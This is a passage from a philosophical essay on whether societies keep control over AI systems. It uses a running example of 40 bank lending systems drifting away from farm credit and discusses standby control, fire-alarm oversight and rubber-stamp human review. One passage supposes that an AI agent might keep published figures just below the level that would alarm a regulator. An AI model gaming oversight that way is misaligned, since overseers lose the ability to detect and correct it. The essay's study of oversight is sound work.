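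Even if the cases succeed, they offer little comfort about drift, because responsibility depends on how things actually came about, while people worried about drift need to know what they could do next. Suppose the supplier of the banks' model has secretly arranged for lending to small farms to rise by 5 per cent this year whatever the regulator orders. The regulator studies the question and orders a 5 per cent rise, and the banks carry out the order. If the extra debt ruins the farms, the regulator can't excuse itself by pointing to an arrangement that was never used. But it would be foolish to rely on this regulator next year, when it may want something else.

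Frankfurt's argument also conflicts with Dahl's. The outcome was certain whether or not Jones chose it, so M is zero and Jones has no power over it by Dahl's measure. Anyone who bases the exercise view on both arguments has to decide whether Jones exercised control.

### An ability that requires activity

Chin and colleagues combine elements of both views. They define control as an ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which fits the capacity view, but they add that the goals must be within plausible reach and must not be "a foregone conclusion". They also call control "an active state" that requires someone or something to be acting. The condition about foregone conclusions excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. By the same reasoning, borrowers do not control credit if the AI systems would serve them well whatever anybody did.

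Control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. There must also be a working *control loop*, in which someone or something senses what is going on, decides what to do, intervenes, and then looks again. The controller needs *requisite variety*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise. A heater that can't warm a room during a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature only once a year. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company, for example, depends on its drivers wanting to arrive on time.

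The regulator would therefore need to be able to decide that farm credit matters and to notice when it falls. It would also need a response of the right strength, and suspending all 40 systems may be far too crude for trouble in one trade. The regulator would also depend on banks and officials whose own aims didn't undermine the response.

The control loop explains how an ability can also be an active state. Chin and colleagues allow for a decision to do nothing, after which the loop returns to sensing. On their account, a regulator that reviews lending every year without intervening can therefore be in control. A regulator with the same statute and the same record of no interventions is not in control if it stopped reviewing lending in the second year.

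They also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that prevents it from ever running at full power. Control requires effective variety, so a regulator whose directors would never order a suspension fails, however good its plans are. That regulator fares better under the plain capacity view.

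Exercising control doesn't require people to make every decision. A delivery company can get its parcels delivered without controlling how its driver takes a corner. Similarly, a society could give up control of individual loans and keep control of what lending is for. But rules that keep the parts of a system aligned also limit how they can respond to surprises. If a regulator imposed one strict lending formula on all 40 banks, they would be easier to direct but would have fewer ways to cope with a failed harvest.

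Chin and colleagues apply the four requirements to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. For humanity, they are concerned with gradual erosion of control, and they name technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals as domains where control may matter most. They argue that AI far below superhuman ability can reduce humanity's control even if no AI gains control. In one of their examples, fake evidence generated by AI overwhelms the courts, although nothing else has taken charge of them.

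Humanity's goals are harder to identify than a court's. Chin and colleagues let an observer infer the goals of a loose group from its behaviour, so mathematics as a field can have the goal of finding mathematical truths even though nobody set it. They admit that such attributions may be rather subjective. This is a more serious problem for structural misalignment. If lending drifts towards salaried people in cities, an observer who infers a society's goals from its conduct could conclude that this was the goal and that the society is achieving it very reliably. People can use the definition to detect drift only if they can say what they want independently of what their systems already do.

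### Approval that changes nothing

The main difficulty for the exercise view is that people can act without having any effect. Dahl encountered this when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that a senator who merely guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank at the top, which he called the problem of the chameleon.

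Dahl also imagined a company president whose top officials carry out every new policy he announces, but the head of the sales department had first proposed each policy to him. An official who approves whatever an AI system recommends can have an equally impressive record, in which every file contains a human decision that takes effect.

The Iran war is one example. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's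 Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. One reviewer working without a break could have done little more than glance at each, while fifty working round the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each. People may also have examined some of the targets before the war began. The number of reviewers is not public. Without knowing that and how many targets they rejected, outsiders cannot tell whether the final decision involved real judgement or was only a formality.

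More time doesn't guarantee an effective review either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by more than 20 points on average.

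The trial was small, and no real patient depended on the answers. The doctors were not simply copying the advice, since they would presumably have scored far worse if they had. But the advice still led them towards the wrong answer, even though they had more than twelve minutes for each case and were free to ignore it. Nominal control seems to be a matter of degree, since a reviewer can catch some errors and miss others while signing every file in the same way.

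### What makes exercise effective

Defenders of the exercise view can reply that only effective exercise counts, so a signature is not control if the official would have given it whatever the file contained. This reply is right, but it requires a way to tell which signatures are effective.

One could use Dahl's measure and compare what happens with and without reviewers. Suppose a bank in the lending country sends 1,000 of its system's recommendations to human reviewers, who change two of them. The reviewers have made a difference in 0.2% of cases. They may approve almost anything, or the system may have made only two mistakes and they caught both. To find out, an auditor could plant wrong recommendations, as Qazi and colleagues did, and see how many the reviewers reject. But this would measure what the reviewers can do when the system is wrong, which is a capacity.

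The exercise view still depends on capacities, even in Frankfurt's cases, where Jones acts effectively although he has no alternative. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, guidance requires a different capacity, which is that the learner's judgement can respond to reasons. If she would have decided to turn right even on seeing a pedestrian in the road, with no instructor to stop her from doing anything else, it is doubtful that she was guiding the car in any useful sense. The exercise view can still require more than the capacity view does, namely that somebody actually watches and decides.

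Structural misalignment makes that demand more reasonable than elsewhere. A fire brigade can sleep between fires because somebody will call when there is one. If 40 lending systems gradually abandon a region, there may be no single event that would prompt anyone to alert the regulator. The regulator can't correct a problem it hasn't noticed, so defenders of the capacity view have their own reason to require somebody to keep watch.

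The case for requiring actual intervention is much weaker. It would be perverse to ask a regulator to overrule good lending decisions to prove that it was in control. But if a regulator watches closely, would act if it had to, and has never needed to, its records alone aren't enough to tell whether the banks would have lent the same way with nobody watching.

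## The view that unused power counts when it shapes behaviour

Someone who accepts much of both views could hold that an unused power counts if its holder would use it when things went wrong, or if other people behave differently because they expect its holder to use it.

*Standby control* is readiness to act, while an *anticipated reaction* occurs when one party adjusts its conduct because it expects another to intervene. Either can exist without the other. A regulator might study lending every month and be ready to suspend the AI systems as soon as farm credit collapsed, but if no banker has heard of this power, it hasn't changed a single loan. If the directors have instead privately agreed never to suspend anything, but every banker believes they are eager to, the banks will behave well, but the country will have no protection if one of them defies the regulator. Evidence of either is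 therefore poor evidence of the other. Drift that nobody intends is also much harder to prevent through anticipation.

### Posts beside a rolling ball

Standby control falls between active control, where stepping in is routine, and a reserve power, which its holder could use but has no settled disposition to use. Pettit calls it virtual control. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, traces the idea to two of Pettit's works from 1993 and 1995. Pettit was defending economists there against the complaint that their models make people far too selfish, rather than writing about regulators. Most of us, for example, return a phone call because it would be rude not to, without working out what we stand to gain.

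His answer was that self-interest is usually inactive but takes effect when needed. In the version in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000), people follow custom until a decision threatens to harm their interests badly. Then "alarm bells" ring and they start to consider what they could lose. Pettit compares self-interest to posts on either side of a rolling ball. While the ball rolls straight, the posts do nothing. They don't explain why it started rolling or what keeps it moving, but they do explain why it would stay on course if the wind picked up. Pettit calls this property resilience. It gives the intermediate view a good reason why a power can matter even if it is never used, because good lending that a regulator stands ready to restore is more dependable than good lending that just happens.

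But a regulator is a less reliable safeguard than a post, because it has to notice that something is wrong. Pettit lists facts that could set off the alarm bells: the situation is unusual, the person has been hurt before, similar people are doing better, or the person's behaviour has started to drift. Most of these would be missing in the lending country. Each refusal is routine, and nobody has been hurt in ten quiet years. If all 40 banks are moving in the same direction, none looks worse than its peers. That leaves only the drift, which is spread over eight years, so nobody will see it unless somebody has kept the figures.

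Hindriks objects that in Pettit's examples the standby cause was at work all along. Pettit suggests that American slaveholders might have acted from habit and ideology, with economic interest standing by to keep slavery going when it was challenged. Hindriks replies that slaves were cheap labour bought on a market, so self-interest was surely involved from the start. This is a problem for a theory of what explains behaviour, but similar evidence about the regulator would help show that its unused power shapes what banks do. If a bank's compliance staff ask every spring what the regulator would think of the new lending model, the regulator's power is affecting loans each time, even though the official record shows no use of it.

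### Influence with a direction

A power can shape behaviour without controlling it. In *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control* (2008), Pettit argues that control needs both influence and direction, meaning that the controller has to make a difference that tends towards something the controller wants. An essay about Pettit's work, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, offers a counterpart to Dahl's man on the street corner. Someone who stands in the road waving his arms will at least distract the drivers, but he can't direct them unless they recognise his signals as having some authority.

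Pettit (2013) applies the same standard to government in *Democratic control*. He argues that people control the state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. The influence must also be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious", which roughly means that each person has a share in it, it doesn't depend on somebody else's permission, and it works.

The requirement of direction matters because fear of a regulator can easily push banks the wrong way. Suppose the banks expect a suspension if too many borrowers default. Their safest response is to refuse anybody who looks risky, including the small farms that the regulator was hoping to protect. The power has then shaped behaviour and made the drift worse. In a related argument, the economist Canice Prendergast's *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example,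 argues that officials under external monitoring become excessively worried about being investigated. Such an official has a reason to avoid whatever might draw a complaint, even when it is part of the job.

So the intermediate view needs to be more precise. An unused power counts only if it moves behaviour towards what its holders want, which requires them to want something definite enough for others to act on. Banks may fear a regulator that has never said what lending is for, but it can't guide their lending because they don't know what it wants.

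### The rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich gave the classic account of influence that leaves no visible trace. His rule of anticipated reactions, set out in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), is that people often adjust what they do to the reaction they expect from someone else, so the other person never has to react. A minister who expects to lose a vote may drop a bill before parliament sees it. A researcher who counted government defeats would find none and might conclude that parliament was weak, even though ministers had dropped bills for fear of losing.

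Dahl's measure of power needs adjusting for such cases because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A doesn't, and here A never acts. We should instead compare a world in which A has the power with one in which A lacks it. If small farms get 9 per cent of lending now and would have got 6 per cent had parliament repealed the statute, the regulator's power is responsible for three percentage points, even though the regulator has suspended nothing. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), the political scientist Jack Nagel similarly defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. By that standard, we should ask whether the banks would have lent differently if the regulator had wanted something different. This is a good question because it tests both influence and direction, but we can't answer it from the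 record alone, since banks that fear a regulator can have the same lending record as banks that ignore one.

The threat can deter bad lending without making it impossible. Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, says that protection against domination need only make interference "suitably difficult or costly", and the same seems true of deterring banks. But bankers have to believe the threat. Suspending all 40 systems would disrupt credit for the whole country, so a banker can reasonably doubt that the regulator would do it over one trade. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the general point that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and firms know this, so a range of milder penalties deters better. On the intermediate view, a power to fine one bank or restrict one lending model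 could therefore give the regulator more control over everyday lending than the power to suspend all 40 systems.

### When a silent alarm is good news

Even a regulator with believable threats can't watch every loan. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, addressed the same problem in the US Congress, which critics accused of neglecting to supervise government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe "police patrol" oversight as centralized, active and direct, with legislators holding hearings, reading documents and commissioning studies. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies for them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that what looked like neglect was largely a preference for alarms, because patrols use up legislators' time on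 decisions that bother nobody, while answering an alarm lets them take credit for helping someone who has complained. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, a study of congressional oversight, traces the beginnings of this idea to Morris Ogul, who in 1976 had observed "latent" influence where critics saw only inactivity.

The argument is a persuasive reply to people who measure control by counting hearings, but it shows only that a legislature that holds few hearings may be in control. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes a debate in which some scholars assume that expert officials systematically mislead legislators and conclude that delegation amounts to abdication, while others point to how much oversight there is and assume that it is enough. The absence of alarms is consistent with both views.

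Farmers' silence should reassure the regulator only to the extent that they are more likely to complain when lending has drifted badly than when it hasn't. Suppose the regulator starts the year thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of bad drift, and that farmers would complain in 90 per cent of years with bad drift and 10 per cent of years without it. If the year passes without a complaint, the chance of bad drift falls to just under 3 per cent. If farmers would complain in 30 per cent of years with bad drift, the chance falls only to 16 per cent. If they are equally likely to complain either way, it stays at 20 per cent.

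Silence is a good sign, then, only if people who are harmed notice the harm, connect it to something the regulator can change, and find it worth complaining about. Their complaints must also reach an official who will act on them, or people will learn not to bother. Structural misalignment makes nearly all of these conditions harder to meet. A farmer refused by five banks sees five private judgements about her farm. She can't see that the other farms in the valley have been refused too, and neighbours who expected a refusal never applied. The harm is visible only across all the farms, and no single complainant has that information. Fire alarms work best for groups that are already organised and know what they are losing, so a bankers' association might raise one quickly.

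The regulator can improve the alarm by publishing lending figures for each trade and district, which a farmers' union or a local newspaper could then check. But banks might avoid setting off a sensitive alarm by discouraging weak applicants from applying, which would keep recorded refusals low.

### Approving what one has no time to check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. It explains how someone can keep the right to decide while somebody else makes most of the decisions. In its model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects, and each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. Some projects are disastrous, so neither would choose one without knowing what it is worth. If the principal is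 informed, the principal picks the best project. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes its own favourite, and the principal approves it because the proposal is on average better than nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Suppose the principal is informed with probability 0.1 and the agent with probability 0.9. The principal then decides 10 per cent of cases. The agent's proposal goes through in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 9 per cent. The best project is worth 100 to the principal. If the agent's favourite is worth 80 to the principal, the expected value is

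0.10 × 100 + 0.81 × 80 = 74.8

and if the agent's favourite is worth only 20, it is

0.10 × 100 + 0.81 × 20 = 26.2

The principal has the same formal authority in both cases and intervenes equally often. An auditor who looked only at how often the principal intervened would rate the two arrangements the same, though one is nearly three times as valuable.

Aghion and Tirole found that looking more closely has a drawback for the principal, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to find out about the projects. Under a simple assumption about how burdensome effort is, the agent's chance of being informed equals the principal's chance of being uninformed, which fits the numbers above. If the principal then becomes informed half the time, the agent's chance of being informed falls to 0.5.

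| Principal informed | Principal decides | Agent's proposal passes | Nothing happens | Value if agent's choice is worth 80 | Value if agent's choice is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% | 81% | 9% | 74.8 | 26.2 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 25% | 25% | 70.0 | 55.0 |

So, leaving aside the effort of getting informed, closer supervision slightly reduces the value a principal gets from a good agent and more than doubles the value from a bad one. A principal who never learned anything would control nothing but would get even more from the good agent, an expected value of 80.

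This argument for leaving agents alone is weaker when the agent is an AI system. Human subordinates may stop trying when their boss keeps overruling them. There is no obvious reason why a lending system would assess applicants less carefully if a regulator could reverse its decisions, although the bank that pays for the system might invest less in improving it.

The model also leaves open why the agent's choice is worth 80. The agent may want much the same things as the principal, in which case the principal's authority has done little in the 81 per cent of cases where the principal approves the agent's proposal. Or the agent may have learned what the principal will accept and dropped its worst ideas before proposing anything, as in Friedrich's rule. On the intermediate view, the principal gets credit for those cases only in the second situation. This view also suggests looking for trouble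 in the tenth of cases where the principal knows enough to compare the agent's choice with its own. There the principal's choice improves on the agent's by 20 points with the good agent and by 80 with the bad one. Those cases are a fair guide to the rest only if the agent can't tell in advance which ones the principal will look into.

### A planned handover in Utah

Regulators can arrange such a comparison on purpose. On 5 October 2026, Utah's state-approved pilot of an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

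The pilot is a planned move from exercised control to standby control. At first, nothing reaches a patient without a doctor's approval. For the next 400 patients, a doctor still reviews every decision, but may be correcting a treatment that has already started. This is tolerable for a skin cream but would be absurd for surgery. In the last stage, most decisions go unreviewed.

How much protection remains depends on how common the mistakes are. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200, and the doctors recognise every mistake they see. There is a 61 per cent chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake, so a clean first stage would be weak evidence that the system is safe. The chance that all 500 include none is only 8 per cent. Now suppose the service grows to 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor samples 20. The sample has about a 10 per cent chance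 of including a serious mistake in any given week, so finding the first would take more than ten weeks on average, by which time about 50 patients would have been affected. If an update made one prescription in ten wrong, the doctor would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing a bad one within the first week. These rates are invented, but small samples generally reveal widespread faults sooner than rare ones.

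Sampling amounts to standby control only if a bad result has a consequence, such as a return to approving every prescription. If that consequence is believable, sampling also creates an anticipated reaction. Nolla knows that a doctor may check any of the week's prescriptions, so it has a reason to fix problems before a doctor finds them. The AI system doesn't have to know or care about the sampling, because a single company, Nolla, answers for everything the system prescribes and can change how it works.

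### Who would respond to the threat?

The lending country has no equivalent of Nolla. Forty banks produce the drift together, and none is responsible for all of it. Someone has to do the anticipating, and the three candidates are the bank managers, the AI systems and the market.

The managers are the most promising, because they can read a statute and imagine a suspension. But even managers who understand the threat and take it seriously may have little reason to act. Suppose a suspension would cost each bank 100 million, and lending in farming districts has fallen so far that there is a 10 per cent chance of one this year. Each bank could do its share to restore farm lending at a cost of 1 million. If all 40 did so, the danger would disappear and each would avoid an expected loss of 10 million. A single bank acting alone, however, would cut the chance of suspension by only about a quarter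 of a percentage point, which is worth 250,000 to the bank, far less than the 1 million it would spend.

The threat works better when it is aimed at one bank, as Ayres and Braithwaite's milder penalties would be, because it then deters that bank from breaking a rule. But structural misalignment may arise without any bank breaking a rule. The regulator would first have to turn the system-wide problem into duties for each bank, such as a minimum share of lending in farming districts. Managers could then anticipate penalties for failing to meet those duties, but the regulator would already have exercised some control by setting them.

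The AI systems themselves are less likely to respond to the threat of suspension. Ten years of loan repayment data contain no suspensions, so a model trained on them has no data connecting a refusal in a farming town with being switched off. A threat that has never been carried out, perhaps because it always works, leaves no examples to learn from. A bank could build the threat in by penalising the model for abandoning a district, but then the bank would be anticipating the suspension, not the model. A more general AI agent could read the statute and the regulator's speeches and work out what would provoke a suspension. It might respond by lending more to farms, or it might equally keep the published figures just below the level that would alarm anyone, as a human manager might.

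Competition can shape behaviour without anyone foreseeing anything. Pettit mentions economists who explain firms' decision-making procedures by the fact that firms with more profitable procedures survive, whether or not anyone understood why the procedures worked. But this kind of selection requires some firms to actually gain or lose, and a power the regulator has never used has neither driven a careless bank out of business nor rewarded a careful one. If abandoning farms is profitable, competition favours banks that ignore the threat over cautious ones. Investors could change this by charging more to lend to banks that risk suspension, but then the investors would have to anticipate the regulator's actions, and they would find it just as hard to tell which of the 40 banks is to blame.

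Pettit also allows for *virtual selection*, in which a process that isn't operating now would start if a useful institution were threatened. He thinks golf clubs would survive a rise in fees, because members who thought of leaving would remember how much business they do there. But when everyone would notice a loss and nobody could do anything about it alone, he thinks the mechanism works only if a central agency, such as a government, can be expected to step in. Credit in the lending country seems to be such a case.

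If so, the banks' caution gives the intermediate view little support, and the view has to rest on the regulator's readiness to act. To be ready, the regulator must know its powers and have a plan for using them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, points out that an agent that doesn't know it has the means to interfere isn't really able to interfere, so a statute that every official has forgotten would give the regulator no power. He also describes the people in a democracy as a team that takes its plans from a constitution and can control government only in circumstances for which it has "ready response plans". The regulator may have a plan for fraud at one bank and another for a software failure at all of them. It may well have none for 40 lawful systems that take eight years to stop lending in a valley. Such a plan would have to specify how much lost credit is too much, and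 farmers, city borrowers and finance ministers are unlikely to agree on that.

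## What it takes for a society to be able to choose

Even if the regulator has no plan for slow and lawful drift, its officials can still say that they could suspend the 40 lending systems if they chose. Every claim about unused steering capacity depends on a condition like "if they chose". Philosophers have long struggled to explain what it means to say that a person could do something if they chose, and most of their difficulties have counterparts in politics. A society also faces a difficulty that a single person doesn't, since its members may all want the same thing and still fail to act.

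### Where "could if it tried" goes wrong

The best-known account of ability is the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states it roughly as follows:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

On this account, the regulator can restore human lending if and only if people would decide loans again if the regulator tried to make that happen. The definition gets most everyday cases right. It also allows for unused abilities, as defenders of the capacity view need it to.

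The philosopher Keith Lehrer showed in 1968 that it can imply that people have abilities they lack. He imagined being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he is pathologically averse, perhaps because they remind him of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it. But he can't bring himself to choose to take one, so he can't take one. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter mentions the starker case of a comatose patient who would move an arm if they tried, but can't try.

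A public can be in Lehrer's position. Suppose human underwriters in the lending country were once caught refusing loans to a minority, and the scandal ended several careers. Twenty years later, no politician will suggest letting people judge borrowers again, and voters recoil from the idea without hearing the reasons. It is still true that parliament would restore human lending within a month if voters wanted it, but that is little help to a farmer whom the machines have wrongly refused.

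A firm refusal can, however, be a choice rather than an inability. Voters who have compared the two kinds of lending and prefer the machines are choosing, and they may be right. The difference between choice and inability is whether their opinion would change if the machines began to do badly and people found out. A public whose opinion no evidence could change is in much the same position as Lehrer with the candy.

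Adding that S must also be able to try doesn't repair the definition, because it uses the idea of ability to explain ability. Donald Davidson saw this problem and replaced trying with having the desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't help, because Lehrer's imagined person can't have the desire. Anyone who says that a society could change course therefore has to show separately that it could come to want to do so.

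The definition can also wrongly imply that people lack abilities they have. If a good golfer misses an easy putt because of a gust of wind, it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, since she did try. But she is still able to sink putts like that one. Likewise, if the regulator ordered a suspension in the week that floods closed half the country's bank branches, and the order failed, that would be weak evidence about what the regulator can do in other weeks. A single success can mislead too. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in some sense, but had no control over it. Similarly, if the regulator writes the banks a stern letter and farm lending recovers because wheat prices have doubled, the country has got the result it wanted without controlling it.

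### Injunctions and sudden repeals

Philosophers had a similar problem defining fragility. A glass packed in styrofoam is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, because the packaging would *mask* its fragility. They also imagined a fragile glass that would turn to steel just before a blow landed. Whatever would remove its fragility in this way is called a *fink*.

An injunction works like the styrofoam. Suppose the regulator orders a suspension and the banks persuade a judge to block it until a trial in two years' time. The regulator still has the statute, the staff and the plan, but it can't enforce the suspension before the trial. A repeal can work like the change to steel. Suppose the banks have enough friends in parliament to abolish the power on the day the regulator gives notice. The statute was in force for the previous ten years, so an auditor who checked it each January would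 have found nothing wrong, but it is gone when the regulator needs it.

A society can also gain a power only when it needs it. Vetter describes a dead electrical wire that would go live as soon as a conductor touched it. A parliament might likewise pass an emergency law overnight if credit collapsed, so the lack of such a law now doesn't prove that the country couldn't respond.

Some philosophers say that masks and finks leave the underlying ability in place. Randolph Clarke replied that if something would stop me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, it isn't up to me whether I use my ability. This seems right for the regulator, because an official whose every order would be blocked or abolished isn't in charge of lending, however well trained the staff are.

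It is less clear whether the country can change course, because the judge and the members of parliament are part of the country too. If parliament repeals the regulator's power after an open debate, the regulator can't change course, but the country may have chosen not to through its elected representatives. Whether the country can still steer depends on why parliament would repeal the power and whether voters could replace the members who did.

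### How often an attempt would succeed

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the *general* ability to serve. She has the *specific* ability only when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Specific ability is close to Morriss's ableness, but it depends on the deadline. The player can't serve now, but she can serve by this evening if somebody lends her a racquet. A country whose underwriters have all taken other jobs may be unable to restore human lending this week but able to do so within six months. Many disputes about whether a society "can" do something are partly about how much time to allow.

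An ability may also depend on favourable conditions, as when a player can serve only if there is no wind. Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) accounts for this by defining ability, in simplified form, as success in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to act. On this definition, the missed putt doesn't show that the golfer lacks the ability, because one failure in a hundred leaves the proportion high. The definition also makes ability a matter of degree, which suits institutions.

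The result depends heavily on which situations count as relevant. In this invented example, the regulator usually succeeds in ordinary years but struggles in a recession, and it rarely succeeds if the banks resist together.

| Conditions | Chance that a suspension works | Share of all years | Share of years in which the regulator would want to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 60% | 10% |
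| Recession | 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| Banks resist together | 0.1 | 10% | 40% |
| Overall success rate | | 70% | 38% |

An official who averages over all years will report a 70 per cent success rate. On Jaster's account the right figure is 38 per cent, because only situations in which the regulator intends to act count, and those tend to be difficult. Similarly, the share of all houses that a fire brigade can reach overstates its ability if it can't reach the ones that catch fire.

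Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, describes the proportion of failed attempts as perhaps the most natural measure of how fallible an ability is, but thinks that philosophers still lack an adequate account. For regulators, it also matters when the failures occur, which this measure doesn't show. Two regulators could each succeed 70 per cent of the time, but if one fails at random and the other fails whenever the largest bank objects, the second doesn't control that bank at all. The success rate also largely fails to address Lehrer's case, because it covers only situations in which the agent already intends to act.

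Vetter raises a different objection to defining abilities by what happens when people try. People exercise some abilities without trying, as when a cyclist keeps her balance through dozens of small movements she never decides to make. Societies have done something similar through what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, since an economy that needs workers tends to serve people without anyone planning it. If AI systems take over the work, people may have to achieve deliberately what used to happen without planning, and past success is poor evidence that they can.

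### When a crowd has a power

Many reassuring claims about AI are about the power of a country's people, or of humanity as a whole, to act. Unlike a regulator, these groups have no board that can vote to do so. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's republicanism runs into serious difficulty because it relies on a power of this kind.

Pettit holds that the people's readiness to resist the state is ultimately what keeps it from dominating them. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, so the people must hold this power together. Simpson accepts that such collective powers exist. For example, holidaymakers on a beach can form a chain to rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone, and it would be odd to say that they lacked this power until they linked arms.

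But if unorganised people can hold a power, they can hold harmful ones too. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. All three are benevolent, and none has thought of doing so. On Pettit's principles, a single benevolent master who could interfere at will still dominates his slave, and Simpson sees no reason why three should be different. All of us are surrounded by people who could overpower us if they joined forces. So the people dominate every individual if they have the power to resist the state, and the state does if they lack it. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible.

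Simpson tests whether a group has a shared power by imagining that all its members coordinate to will the same thing, holding everything else fixed, and asking whether it would happen. For humanity, the answer is very often yes. If everyone who builds, funds, powers and uses AI systems together willed the systems to stop, they would stop. But he adds that one must first settle whether the members could coordinate at all. People who say that humanity could stop if it wanted usually skip this step, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

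In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply by making it central to their account. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully together, and two of them, strangers to each other, would like to. As things are, they can't, because neither knows what the other wants, neither can safely ask, and they have no agreed time or place. Lovett and Pettit call such people a merely *potential* team. The members of a *capable* team, if they came to share the wish, would all know that they shared it and know of a way to act on it.

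A team can have the capacity to act without using it. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in a southern US state in the early 20th century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders the newcomer out, the rest will go along and help if necessary. They have power over the newcomer even if nobody gives the order.

In the same way, the people can control a government if citizens generally know that others will back anyone who protests against abuse, and if civic groups are ready to organise. Memories of past resistance help because they give people a plan to follow. The same habits make it hard to gang up on a random individual, because others would condemn anyone who proposed it. Lovett and Pettit admit that people may not be able to act as a team where they fear the authorities or have lost interest in politics. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett defend republican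 freedom against related objections in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (2019).

This is a good reply because it makes an unused popular power depend on facts that someone could investigate, such as whether people expect support and know where to go. Simpson's masters are still a problem, since three men in one house could quickly become a capable team. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may reasonably fear this even though, on their view, the masters don't yet dominate him. Similarly, an unorganised public that could organise in a week has much more capacity to steer than one that would need ten years.

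The reply is less reassuring about drift. A cancelled election is public, and everyone knows roughly what a protest against it looks like. A farmer who learns that lending in her valley has halved over eight years doesn't know whether anyone else minds, and even if others do, it isn't obvious what they would do together. She and her neighbours may be a team capable of resisting a coup but still only a potential team when the problem is their banks.

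### One change in a crowd of a hundred

People may know what others want and still wait for them to move first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with thresholds from 0 to 99 and one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

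If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second. He warns against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does.

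The same arithmetic applies to stopping AI development. Suppose 100 companies build advanced AI, and each would stop once a certain number of the others had stopped. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, all the companies stop. If the company with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the company with a threshold of 0 would stop. A survey of directors would hardly distinguish the two groups, since nearly everyone in both would sincerely say, "We would stop if the others did." "Humanity could stop if it wanted" can therefore be a fair summary of what people want but a very bad prediction of what they will do.

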